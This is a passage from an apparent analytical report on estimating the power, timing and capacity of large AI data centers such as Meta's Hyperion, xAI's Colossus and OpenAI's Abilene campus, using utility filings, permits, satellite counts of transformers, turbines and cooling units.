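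Entergy filed a second, larger application on March 25, 2026, for an adjacent Meta project called Evest. According to Burgess (2026), an energy consultant who testified for two of the groups contesting the plan, Entergy wants to build seven more gas units totaling about 5.3 GW. Meta would pay for nine 230 kV switching stations and 20 to 30 miles of 230 kV line, due in August 2030, and for a 90-mile 500 kV line from Smalling to El Dorado, due in December 2030. Another 500 kV line, about 150 miles long, would follow at the end of 2031. The commission has scheduled its vote for December 16, 2026. Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, reports that opponents have asked a court to stop the vote.

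### The filings and the satellite record

Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* dates the main stages of construction from satellite images and, based on a Meta blog post, gives January 2028 as the expected start of operation for the first phase. The last column of the table shows how long before that date each stage occurred.

| Date | Event | Evidence | Months before operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2024 | Entergy files its application | regulator's file | 38 |
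| December 20, 2024 | Land clearing begins | satellite images | 36 |
| June 27, 2025 | Entergy announces the start of work at Smalling | press release | 30 |
| August 20, 2025 | The commission takes up the case and approves it | regulator's file | 28 |
| October 19, 2025 | Foundations of the main buildings under way | satellite images | 26 |
| April 19, 2026 | First two roofs finished, much of their cooling plant in place | satellite images | 20 |
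| December 1, 2026 | Grid equipment for a 1.8 GW load due in service | grid operator's plan | 13 |
| End of 2027 | New 500 kV lines due | Entergy's schedule | 0 |

Company statements and satellite images agree well where they overlap. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) dates the groundbreaking to December 2024, the month in which the clearing appears in satellite images. Epoch AI's timeline covers the campus buildings but not the first earthworks at the Smalling substation, so the starting date there comes from Entergy's announcement.

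The application preceded the clearing by 51 days, so it would have given anyone already watching the area by satellite only that much extra warning. It was far more useful for explaining the clearing, because a cleared field in Richland Parish could have become almost anything, and the application connected it to more than two gigawatts of new power plant for one customer. Entergy knew about the project earlier. Its chief executive testified that, to meet Meta's schedule, the company had to begin engineering, order equipment with long lead times and enter the grid operator's queue in 2024.

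For the second project, the filing should give much longer notice, more than four years before the first of the 230 kV stations is due. An earlier public clue came seven weeks before the filing, when Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl* that Meta had bought about 1,400 acres next to the original site.

The approval date was a poor guide to the start of work. Crews had been clearing land for eight months when the commissioners voted, and Entergy had broken ground at Smalling nearly eight weeks before the vote. Entergy could start early because the settlement treats the substations that Meta pays for as exempt from the commission's certification rules. Those substations appear in the public file because Entergy described them in the same case as the gas plants and the Sarepta line, which did need approval. A data center that existing power stations and lines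 could supply might leave far fewer public records.

The buildings at Hyperion are well ahead of the planned opening. With Epoch AI's default allowance of 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, the first halls would have opened in September 2026. The actual forecast is 15 months later and coincides with the completion of the new 500 kV lines. Progress on the grid works is therefore probably a better guide to the opening date here than the roofs are.

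But they don't set a firm earliest date. Smalling also connects to the existing 500 kV line, so some power can flow as soon as its transformers are working. Epoch AI's entry for December 1, 2026 lists "new power stations" in service for a 1.8 GW load. This presumably refers to substations, because the gas plants are not due until 2028. Epoch AI last updated the page in September, so the entry described a plan. If Entergy kept to that schedule, Smalling took about 17 months from groundbreaking to service, in the middle of the usual range.

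### From transformers to megawatts

The capacity of a substation's transformers and incoming lines limits how much power it can deliver continuously, so an analyst can use that capacity to put an upper bound on a site's grid supply.

An analyst can count the transformers in a sharp satellite image, but their ratings are harder to establish because the nameplates are not legible from orbit. The voltage and the size of the tank both narrow the range of possible ratings. The analyst can estimate the voltage from the spacing of the conductors and the length of the insulators. Sometimes a filing gives the rating.

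Suppose that an image shows three transformers between 500 kV and 230 kV, and a fourth bay with foundations but no equipment. Suppose also that each transformer has a rating of 1,200 MVA, like the one planned for Sarepta. The settlement's description of Smalling gives neither the number nor the rating of its transformers, so these are assumptions for the sake of the example. With a power factor of 0.95, the calculation runs as follows:

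- With all three in use, the limit is 3 × 1,200 × 0.95 = 3,420 MW.
- Utilities normally plan to keep a large customer supplied after one transformer fails. Two units can deliver 2 × 1,200 × 0.95 = 2,280 MW.
- If a fourth transformer filled the empty bay, the supply with one unit out would rise to 3,420 MW.

A three-phase line's capacity in MVA is √3 times its voltage in kilovolts times its current in thousands of amps. At 500 kV and 3,000 amps, the minimum rating Entergy is using for equipment upgrades at another substation, a line can carry about 2,600 MVA. Four such lines will meet at Smalling: two new ones and the two halves of the existing line, which Entergy will cut and lead into the yard. Any three of them could carry 7,800 MVA, although the grid behind them may be unable to supply that much. In this example, the transformers are the tighter limit.

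The best estimate of the site's maximum facility power is therefore 2,280 MW, which would leave about 1,750 MW for computing at the typical ratio of 1.3 between facility and computing power. The assumed equipment would suit Hyperion's actual request of 1,800 MW quite well. That load needs about 1,895 MVA, which two 1,200 MVA units could supply with a third in reserve. But the estimate is still 27% above the request, and an analyst who counted the reserve unit as working capacity would overestimate the request by 90%.

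Transformers are easy to overcount at a site like this one. At 500 kV, builders often use a separate tank for each of the three phases of the current, because one tank for all three would be too heavy to transport. Three tanks may therefore be a single transformer, and counting them as three would make the estimate three times too high.

The other mistake is to count the same power twice. If the six substations on the campus shared the 1,800 MW equally, each would supply 300 MW and could use three 160 MVA units, as in the example in the section on large power transformers. Those 18 units would total 2,880 MVA. All the power they handle has already passed through Smalling, so adding them to the 3,600 MVA there would count it twice. The resulting 6,480 MVA would be enough for more than three times the requested load. An analyst should add up the transformers at each voltage level separately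 and take the lowest total.

A site with its own turbines could use more power than its substation can deliver, so substation capacity is not a firm upper bound. At Hyperion, overestimating Meta's use is the more likely error. The two gas plants beside the campus will have about 1,500 MW of capacity, but under the settlement they serve all of Entergy's customers, so their capacity does not show how much power Meta will use.

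### The load stays confidential

None of these calculations gives the actual load. Entergy Louisiana's first connection to Hyperion was a 10 MW supply for construction, and Glick reports that Meta plans to reach full demand by 2029. The campus may draw only a small fraction of the transformers' capacity for the first year or two after the main substation enters service.

The filings contain the planned load, but the figures are blacked out in the public versions of both Glick's and Burgess's testimony. Glick's shows that Meta raised its request during the case, but both the old and new amounts are hidden. Some numbers are available elsewhere, such as the grid operator's plan for 1.8 GW. For the second project, WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026) cites an advocacy group's figure of more than 5 GW.

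The commission has been reluctant to require more disclosure. In late July 2026, an administrative law judge recommended that Meta answer subpoenas for, among other things, evidence for its stated power demand. The commissioners voted three to one on August 12 to reject the recommendation. Meta had argued that the documents were irrelevant to the decision and could reveal proprietary technology.

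A little-noticed clause of the first settlement requires Entergy to report Meta's electricity use, demand and billing to the commission's staff every year, and the staff must keep the reports confidential. Once the site is running, a government body will therefore have measurements of its load, which are far better than any estimate from images. An agreement could give the inspectors who verify it access to such reports. Without access, a foreign government would have to rely on the upper bound.

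Filings are more trustworthy than company announcements when the case is disputed. In the first Hyperion case, the commission's staff and the other parties sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information, and seven witnesses testified at a live hearing. This scrutiny can expose weak claims about cost or timing, but it requires open proceedings and organizations with the money to contest the filings, and many countries have neither.

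### Where the grid gives little away

Hyperion needs long new lines because of its size. The campus is close to an existing 500 kV line, and a site of a few hundred megawatts there might have connected to it with one new substation and very little new line. The lines Entergy is building will run beside existing ones for about two-thirds of their route, where the visible change will be a wider corridor, which is easier to overlook than a new one.

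A new substation or line is also weak evidence of a data center on its own, because utilities build them for many other reasons. Entergy Louisiana's *Select transmission projects*, a list dated March 2026, describes nine large projects in progress, and only two of the descriptions mention Meta. The Mount Olive to Sarepta line is not one of those two, although Entergy sought approval for it in the Hyperion case. Neither end of that line is in Richland Parish, so following it would not lead to the campus.

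People with access to the confidential files disagree about whom the Sarepta line is for. Entergy argues that it will make the grid more reliable for everyone and that all customers should share the cost. Glick found no proof that anyone but Meta needs it soon. An analyst who has only pictures should therefore be cautious about naming the user of a substation. Lines that end at a campus with rows of cooling units are good evidence that the campus uses the power, but a substation between several industrial sites proves little about any of them.

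In China and the Gulf, substations are often inside buildings, which hide most of what this method relies on. Possible reasons, according to the Federation of American Scientists, include protection from heat, noise reduction and the use of gas-insulated switchgear (compact equipment in sealed metal enclosures). An analyst may still see the incoming lines or cables, and can sometimes work out the voltage from them, but the roof hides the transformers and any empty bays. Unless images taken during construction show these, the only upper limit on the site's power is the capacity of the lines, which in the example above was more than three times that of the transformers.

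A site without a substation may still be able to run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that some developers start with their own power plant to open sooner, though Epoch AI expects nearly all of them to connect to the grid eventually. The substation at such a site may appear only after the computers are running, too late to give advance warning.

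## A reused factory with new power equipment: xAI's Colossus in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI put its first large data center, Colossus, in a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis, so there was little land to clear. At Hyperion, by contrast, crews began clearing land three years before the planned opening. xAI boasts that it built Colossus in 122 days (Taft, 2025), while the Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. An observer who waited to see cleared land, a steel frame and a new roof would have missed the project. But much of the power equipment had to stand outdoors, and neighbors noticed gas turbines there within two months of the announcement.

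### What changed around the factory

The factory stands in an industrial park. MLGW (2025), the city's electricity, gas and water utility, lists a steel mill, a gas-fired power station and a rail freight terminal among the other tenants. New steelwork attracts less attention there than it would in a field.

In an image from October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations, gas turbines, backup generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers around the main hall. The smallest substation was there before xAI, but most of the rest is new. An analyst can find such additions by comparing images from before and after the change of use, if they have a reason to look at that factory. The image also shows an unpaved lot with what are probably mobile containers for storage or building work. Colossus had been running for more than a year by then, so a construction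 yard doesn't prove that a site hasn't opened yet.

Some of the evidence was in the utility's files, which recorded that xAI paid for an eight-inch connection to the gas main. Computers don't use gas, so such a request is an early hint that the customer plans to generate its own electricity.

### Grid power in three steps

The factory's old substation supplied 8 MW. MLGW's *xAI FAQ*, from July 2024, lists the conditions for raising this to 150 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, had to approve the load, and xAI had to agree to cut its use when the grid was short of power. MLGW also needed to improve a 161 kV line and build a substation beside the factory. Data Center Dynamics put the substation's cost at $24 million. Fortune (2025) reported in January that xAI had started temporary generators while MLGW worked on this first request, for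 150 MW.

By May 2025 the new substation was supplying 142 MW, which brought the total to 150 MW. MLGW was building another substation for a further 150 MW and expected to deliver that power by December if TVA approved.

| Date | Supply from the grid | Gas turbines at the site |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 8 MW | four of 16 MW each, plus smaller ones |
| Spring 2025 | 150 MW | 35, with a combined 422 MW |
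| Early July 2025 | 150 MW | 24 |
| October 2025 | 150 MW, with 150 MW more due by December | 12 |

The substation was a poor guide to when Colossus started. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026) reports that xAI's electricity use rose in April 2025, when the company appears to have fully connected to the new substation. By then the first group of chips had been running for about seven months. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's survey of US data centers with their own power plants, reports that they had been running since early September 2024.

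The size of a substation's yard can help an analyst estimate its capacity, as the third substation at Colossus shows. In July 2024, MLGW published a satellite image with the existing substation northeast of the factory labeled 8 MW and a future one to the northwest labeled 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists later saw a third yard to the southeast, roughly as large as the northwestern one, and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's figure for the northwestern substation is 142 MW, so the label was about 6% too high. Its planned figure for the southeastern one is 150 MW, which matches the Federation's estimate.

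This supports the method less than it appears to, because the 150 MW came from the utility's label and the image only showed that the two yards were alike. MLGW had also announced the second 150 MW five months before the satellite took the picture, so the Federation's estimate was not a blind prediction. A yard's area depends on its voltage and layout as well as its capacity, so the Memphis figure would not help estimate the capacity of a 500 kV substation like Smalling. The utility's figures also describe the power it agreed to supply, and the transformers may be able to carry more. Comparing yards is reasonable for neighboring substations of the same design when a reliable source gives the capacity of one.

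### Thirty-five turbines and one permit

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine, with the shaft driving a generator. Mobile models come on trailers, and GE Vernova, which makes one common type, says it can install a unit in 14 days.

The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* dates the first turbines to shortly after the project was announced on June 5, 2024. On August 1, the center, a nonprofit law firm that represents local groups, asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits and learned that the department had none. Later that month it sent the department the *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), which argued that at least the four 16 MW turbines needed an air permit, even if they were temporary.

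In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. SouthWings, a volunteer pilots' group, photographed the site from a plane on March 31, and the Southern Environmental Law Center published its count on April 9. The center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reports 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, almost as much as a TVA power station in nearby Brownsville. The mayor replied that only 15 were running. Thermal images from a second flight showed more than 30 in operation.

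The law center gave notice on June 17 that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The health department issued a permit for 15 turbines on July 2. xAI had started removing the others, but Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, reported that images still showed 24 on the site. The Federation counted 12 in the October 19 picture.

Sources disagree about xAI's permits. The Federation writes that xAI received permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and then exceeded them. The law center's records request contradicts this, as does Wittenberg (2025), who reports in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that xAI first sought permits six months after it began running turbines. The health department says in the Tri-State Defender that the July permit allows xAI to build and operate 15 turbines with equipment that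 reduces nitrogen oxides. The Federation probably confused the January application with a permit.

Before July 2025, there was no permitted number for the 35 turbines to exceed. The dispute was over whether temporary turbines needed a permit at all. According to the law center, the county decided that they did not, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in January 2026 that they did. The aerial photographs showed how many turbines there were, but an inspector who compared that number with the wrong legal limit would have misdescribed the violation.

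The October count is consistent with the permit, and the Federation takes it as a sign of compliance, but the count covers only one day at one site. By the end of that month, xAI had 18 turbines at another plant less than ten miles away.

### Recognizing turbines and backup generators from above

Analysts recognize the turbines at Colossus by their cylindrical exhaust stacks, which look like circles from above. Beside the stacks are square gray air filters, and beyond those are pale structures shaped like mushroom caps. The turbines stand in rows and all face the same way.

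The shape of the exhaust stack can narrow down a turbine's model. According to NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the second plant, the SMT-130 from Solar Turbines has a round stack and GE Vernova's larger TM2500 has a rectangular one. Selective catalytic reduction, the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides, adds a large boxy duct and a stack about three stories high. An analyst can therefore sometimes tell whether a turbine has the pollution controls that a permit requires.

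The diesel backup generators are boxy, smaller than the turbines, and lack the large air filters. They can resemble battery containers, so a permit or a photograph from the ground helps confirm what they are.

Even when the number and model of the turbines are known, their capacity remains uncertain. The law center's 2024 letter rates the SMT-130 at 16 MW, while the NAACP's complaint puts it at 13 MW. Thomas gives 16.5 MW for the Titan 130, the turbine the SMT-130 is based on. The 15 permitted machines could therefore produce between 195 and about 248 MW. For the TM2500, the complaint gives 22 to 25 MW and Thomas gives 35 MW. These differences may partly reflect different assumptions about air temperature, because gas turbines produce less power in hot weather.

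### Colossus 2 and the power plant across the state line

In March 2025 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would open a second data center, on Tulane Road in the Whitehaven neighborhood. Someone watching for a grid connection would have seen no progress. In May MLGW reported that xAI had first asked for 260 MW and had later discussed as much as 1.1 GW, but had not made a final request. On July 22 MLGW (2025) wrote that it was supplying about half a megawatt to the address and no power to the supercomputer.

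The electricity was to come from Mississippi. Six days earlier, an xAI subsidiary had bought the site of a former power station in Southaven, just across the state line. The first three turbines were there by August 1.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2025 | none | xAI's email to the state regulator about its plans |
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | consultants' emails to the regulator |
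| October 31, 2025 | 18 | aerial photographs |
| January 3, 2026 | at least 27 | aerial photographs |
| May 2026 | 33 | plaintiffs' statement |
| July 30, 2026 | 69 | company statement |

The entries up to January come from the NAACP's complaint. The later ones come from Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* and Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). The plaintiffs have an interest in reporting high numbers, but emails from xAI's own consultants support the early counts, and the company gave the highest count.

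State officials knew of the plan about three months before the public did. They replied to xAI within four days, saying they understood the turbines to be mobile and temporary because each would stay on a trailer. According to the law center, the first public sign came in November 2025, when neighbors complained about the noise.

The turbines took the place of the substation an observer would normally look for, but they also needed a lot of new equipment. The complaint describes concrete pads, at least ten transformers between the rows, power lines, gas and water pipes, and two white buildings that probably hold switching equipment. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that data centers with their own generation need many of the same scarce components as those on the grid. The nitrogen oxides that researchers measured from orbit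 came from the plant's exhaust.

The plant and the data center are on separate properties in different states, so an analyst has to establish that one supplies the other. An image from April 2026 shows both, but proximity alone would be weak evidence because the area also has a TVA power station. The company's statements, and MLGW's denial that it was supplying the computers, make the link much more certain.

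Turbine counts at Southaven will be hard to interpret for some time because permanent turbines are replacing temporary ones. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and the permit board upheld that decision in November, according to Ireland (2026), *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines, which will take about a year according to Campbell (2026), *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. An analyst who adds the two sets together during the changeover would wrongly conclude that the site's power supply is growing by the full number of new turbines.

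The NAACP's lawsuit over the turbines is continuing. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that on October 30, 2026, a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were exempt from permits as mobile sources. The first of them had been on the site for 15 months by then.

### What air permits disclose

Besides the number and capacity of the machines, an application for an air permit usually gives their model, their pollution controls and the most they could emit in a year. The emissions figure can serve as a check on the size of the plant. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* takes from xAI's application a maximum of more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year for the 41 permanent turbines. A simple gas turbine emits very roughly 0.585 US tons of carbon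 dioxide per megawatt-hour. The calculation is then:

- 6,000,000 ÷ 0.585 = about 10.3 million megawatt-hours a year.
- 10,300,000 ÷ 8,760 hours = about 1,170 MW of continuous output.

This is close to the 1.2 GW that Campbell gives for the permanent plant. It is the most the plant could generate under the application's assumptions, and Colossus 2 may use much less.

Documents filed before an application can reveal a project earlier. xAI's consultants sent the EPA a plan for modeling air pollution from Colossus 2, and the law center obtained it through a freedom-of-information request. E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* calculated that generating the power described in the plan would take 40 to 90 turbines, depending on the turbine model.

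At both of xAI's sites, however, the formal permit application came after the turbines, by about six months in Memphis and five and a half in Southaven, where xAI applied on January 14, 2026. Anyone relying on permit applications would have learned of the plants only once they were running. The best record of dates for Southaven is the consultants' correspondence with the regulator, which gives the day each of the first 18 turbines arrived. The NAACP attached it to the complaint, and few outsiders would have read it without the lawsuit.

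Public access also depends on local law. Thomas describes a process that Ohio created in 2025 for power plants that serve a customer directly. The state approves them within 45 days, without public notice or a hearing. This removes one of the usual sources of information, though a separate air permit may still leave some record.

### Why backup generators no longer show a site's size

Data centers have traditionally had enough diesel generators to carry their full load through a power failure. An analyst could roughly estimate a facility's power by counting the generators, subtracting a few spares and multiplying by the capacity of each. This method is now unreliable for AI sites.

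Operators who train AI systems can leave part of the load without backup, because a training run can resume from its last saved state. Gas turbines can also replace diesel generators as backup. According to Thomas, turbines at Abilene will power early training and can serve as backup once the grid connection proves reliable. Such a site may never need a full row of diesel generators.

Large batteries add a further complication. Colossus had 324 MW of them by May 2025, mainly to absorb the sudden swings in power that AI training causes. That figure is the maximum rate at which they can deliver energy, and they would run down in a long outage. The batteries planned for a Meta site in Bowling Green, Ohio, would supply up to 339 MW and hold 678 megawatt-hours, enough for two hours at full output.

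Counting every source of power would overestimate the size of Colossus. In spring 2025 it had 572 MW in total, with 422 MW from turbines and 150 MW from the grid, but Epoch AI puts the whole site at about 300 MW. Some turbines were presumably spares, and others were probably supplying power until the next substation was ready. Rows of backup generators are still good evidence that a building is a data center, but its cooling plant is a better basis for estimating its size.

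### Waits for turbines, engines and diesel sets

Large gas turbines now take longer to arrive than large transformers. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* summarizes an October 2026 report from a US government laboratory, along with related industry figures.

| Equipment | Time from order to delivery |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | more than five years for some models |
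| Smaller gas turbines | 18 to 36 months |
| Gas engines of about 2 MW | 8 to 19 months in one large order |
| Large diesel sets | no comparable recent average |

The engine figure comes from a West Virginia project in Thomas's survey. The project ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar generator sets in January 2026, for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. These are planned dates, and Caterpillar's engines have never run on that scale at a single site. The lack of a figure for diesel sets is a weakness in the public evidence. Waits for them may have grown for similar reasons, since some companies make both kinds of engine.

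Developers can sometimes get equipment sooner than these waits suggest by taking over earlier orders or buying unused machines. The Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the AI company, took over orders that a Texas firm had placed two years earlier for up to 1.7 GW of gas generators. Delivery should follow within two years of the takeover, so the last machines may arrive four years after the original order, and a record of that order would have named the Texas firm, not Anthropic. Another developer bought six unused turbines that the manufacturer had built for a liquefied-gas project. As with reserved production slots for transformers, the order may be old by the time anyone can connect it to a data center.

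### How common on-site generation is

Thomas, who runs the data company Cleanview, searched permits, company filings and press releases for US data centers with plans to generate their own power, and checked their progress in satellite images. Thomas found 59 projects with about 90 GW of planned generation, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. Developers had announced 92% of that generation since the start of 2025.

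| Status of the power plant, mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW |

About 2% of the planned capacity was running, and Colossus and Colossus 2 accounted for 1,498 MW of that, or three-quarters. Most of what is known about how such plants look to outside observers therefore comes from one company, which was unusually fast and attracted unusual scrutiny. Many of the announced plants may never be built, and the next ones to open may look different. One large project in New Mexico has replaced its planned turbines and diesel generators with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and have no turbine stacks to count.

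### The warning time at Colossus

Reusing a factory removed the earliest and longest-lasting signs of construction, and with them most of the warning time. xAI's announcement came three months before the first chips ran. Without it, the earliest sign on record would be residents' reports of turbines, which had reached the law center by August 1, 2024, about five weeks before the chips started running. At Hyperion, the cleared land alone should give three years of warning.

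The equipment that remained visible was distinctive, but it appeared late. Mobile turbines can start running within weeks of delivery, so an image that shows them may have been taken only shortly before computing began, and images taken every few months could miss that interval altogether. Inspectors monitoring an agreement would have to watch large existing buildings as well as cleared land, and check frequently for new substations, turbines and cooling plant. Records of requests for power and gas could give more notice. Local officials in Memphis had been negotiating with xAI behind closed doors for months before the announcement.

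## Estimating capacity from the cooling plant: Omaha, Abilene and Fairwater

A data center can have more turbines and transformers than it needs, as Colossus did, but its computers soon overheat if the cooling plant is too small. The size of the cooling plant therefore limits a site's computing capacity. At most large AI sites, an analyst can count the cooling units in a sharp satellite image, and Epoch AI has built a model that converts the count into megawatts. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates depend heavily on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one type of equipment for another and got a figure three to four times too high. The method also gives little advance notice, because cooling units typically appear only two to eight months before the computers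 start.

### Where the heat comes from

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat as current flows through their circuits. Only a trace leaves the building in another form, such as light in fiber-optic cables. Computers that draw 100 MW therefore give off about 100 MW of heat.

*Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a rule of thumb for the electricity that doesn't go to the computers: 60 to 80% runs the cooling system, 15 to 30% is lost in power conversion and distribution, and 5 to 20% goes to lighting and other uses. At a site with 100 MW of IT power and 130 MW of total facility power, cooling would account for 18 to 24 MW of the 30 MW difference, and everything else for 6 to 12 MW.

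Much of that 6 to 12 MW becomes heat inside the building, so the cooling plant has to remove it along with the computers' 100 MW. The electricity that drives outdoor fans and compressors mostly becomes heat outside, which the indoor cooling loop doesn't have to remove. A site therefore needs somewhat more cooling capacity than its IT power, but less than its facility power.

### Chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers

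In an air-cooled chiller, a refrigerant boils at low pressure and takes heat from the water returning from the data hall. A compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outdoor air, and fans blow air over a coil where the vapor gives up its heat and turns back into liquid. The compressor uses a lot of electricity, but it lets the chiller cool water below the outdoor temperature.

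A cooling tower sprays warm water over a packing material while a large fan draws air through it. A small part of the water evaporates, which removes so much heat that one big fan can serve several megawatts.

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Liquid flows through finned coils and fans blow air over them, with no compressor and no evaporation. It saves water, but it can't cool the liquid below the temperature of the outdoor air, and it needs much more fan area than a cooling tower to remove the same amount of heat. Epoch AI calls the dry coolers at AI sites "air-cooled condensers".

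| Equipment | What carries the heat away | View from above | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Refrigerant, then moving air | Long boxes in rows, each with a grid of small fans | Stargate, Abilene |
| Cooling tower | Evaporating water | Blocks with a few large fans each | Google, Omaha |
| Dry cooler | Moving air alone | Wide arrays of large fans | Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin |

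Chillers are fairly easy to tell from cooling towers and dry coolers if the image is sharp enough to show their fans. Towers and dry coolers can look alike, since both have rows of fans several meters across. Some sites mix the types, such as Colossus, which has towers and chillers, and Colossus 2, which has chillers and dry coolers.

### Epoch AI's formulas

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for relationships between a unit's capacity and its visible features. For an air-cooled chiller, the model predicts capacity from the number of fans. Towers have a model of their own, and fan diameter and floor area also serve as inputs. The rest is arithmetic:

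- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is the ratio of the heat the plant must remove to the IT power. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Ordinary PUE compares energy use over a period such as a year, and is usually a little lower because cooling demand peaks on a few hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Choosing the wrong default changes the estimate of facility power by about 15% but doesn't affect the estimate of IT power.

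When Epoch AI knows the number of chips, it can estimate IT power without looking at the cooling. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment. Epoch AI trusts this method more, but chip counts are harder to get than images of cooling fans.

### Google's towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the model with a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Its caption describes seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and gives a modeled cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. For comparison it uses an air permit with a maximum water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers convert such a flow into heat by way of the cooling tower ton, a unit equal to 4,396 watts:

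- 144,480 gallons a minute ÷ 3 gallons a minute per ton = 48,160 tons.
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 W = about 211.7 MW.

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the comparison contains a mistake. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft permit document from Nebraska's environment agency, gives 144,480 gallons a minute as the total for 14 towers in two buildings. The seven towers of one building circulate half as much, which converts to about 106 MW.

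Either the model overestimated this building by a factor of two, or the 210.5 MW is for both buildings and the caption has the wrong number of towers. The second explanation is more likely, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the IT power of each building as 79 MW, which is plausible with 106 MW of cooling but far too low with 210 MW. The model and the permit therefore probably agree, at about 7.5 MW per fan.

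The agreement is about nominal capacity. Three gallons a minute per ton is a convention that assumes the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If it cooled by 15°F, the same flow would carry 50% more heat. The permit is therefore good evidence of how big the towers are, but weaker evidence of how much heat they remove.

Air permits cover cooling towers because the droplets that escape them carry dissolved minerals, which become fine dust when the water evaporates. Chillers and dry coolers don't release these droplets, so an air permit may not list them. The Omaha permit is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC, so a search for Google could easily miss it.

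Dividing 106 MW of cooling by 79 MW of IT power gives a cooling overhead of 1.34. That is too high, because the overhead has to be below the peak PUE, which Epoch AI normally takes to be 1.2 for Google. The difference could be explained if one of the seven towers is a spare, which would leave about 91 MW of usable capacity and an overhead of 1.15. This is a guess, but spare units are a general problem for this method because they look just like working ones.

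Even an exact figure for IT power would not determine the amount of computing. Epoch AI lists the first and third Omaha buildings at the same 79 MW, but estimates that the first added 40,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and the third added 111,000 in 2026, because Google's newer chips do more computing per watt. It projects that a fifth building with the same power will add about 400,000 in 2028. An analyst who knows the power but not the generation of chips could therefore be wrong about the computing by far more than the cooling model's error.

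Permits can also disclose cooling equipment before it arrives. In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC* gave public notice of a permit for 24 more cooling towers with two cells each. If they are the same size as the existing ones, they could remove about 363 MW of heat. Epoch AI expects two more buildings, which would need only 14 towers of the current design. The notice may also cover the third building, where crews were already installing towers in October 2025, or Google may be planning more than the cleared land suggests. The fourth building's site was still empty in May 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in January 2028, about 18 months after the notice.

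### Six estimates for Abilene

Each of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene has rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, or from 5% below to 29% above the 147 MW that Epoch AI judged most trustworthy.

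The six are not entirely independent, because Epoch AI's analysts produced several of them and the direct reports probably draw on the same design documents. Still, the narrow range is reassuring, since a serious error in the cooling count would have stood out against the other sources.

Later information supports the estimate. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six buildings with a combined 618 MW, or 103 MW each. The developer, Crusoe, had earlier reported the same IT power per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Dividing 147 MW by 103 MW gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the default of 1.4.

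The chips give another check. Epoch AI believes that the first building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. For the first computing cluster at Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes a SpaceX stock market filing with about 110,000 processors of the same type and 210 MW of computing power, or 1.91 kW for each processor and its share of the server. At Abilene this works out as follows:

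- 50,000 × 1.91 kW = about 95 MW of server power.
- 95 MW × 1.14 = about 109 MW of IT power.

The result is 6% above Oracle's figure, although the number of processors is itself approximate.

### The wrong fans at Fairwater

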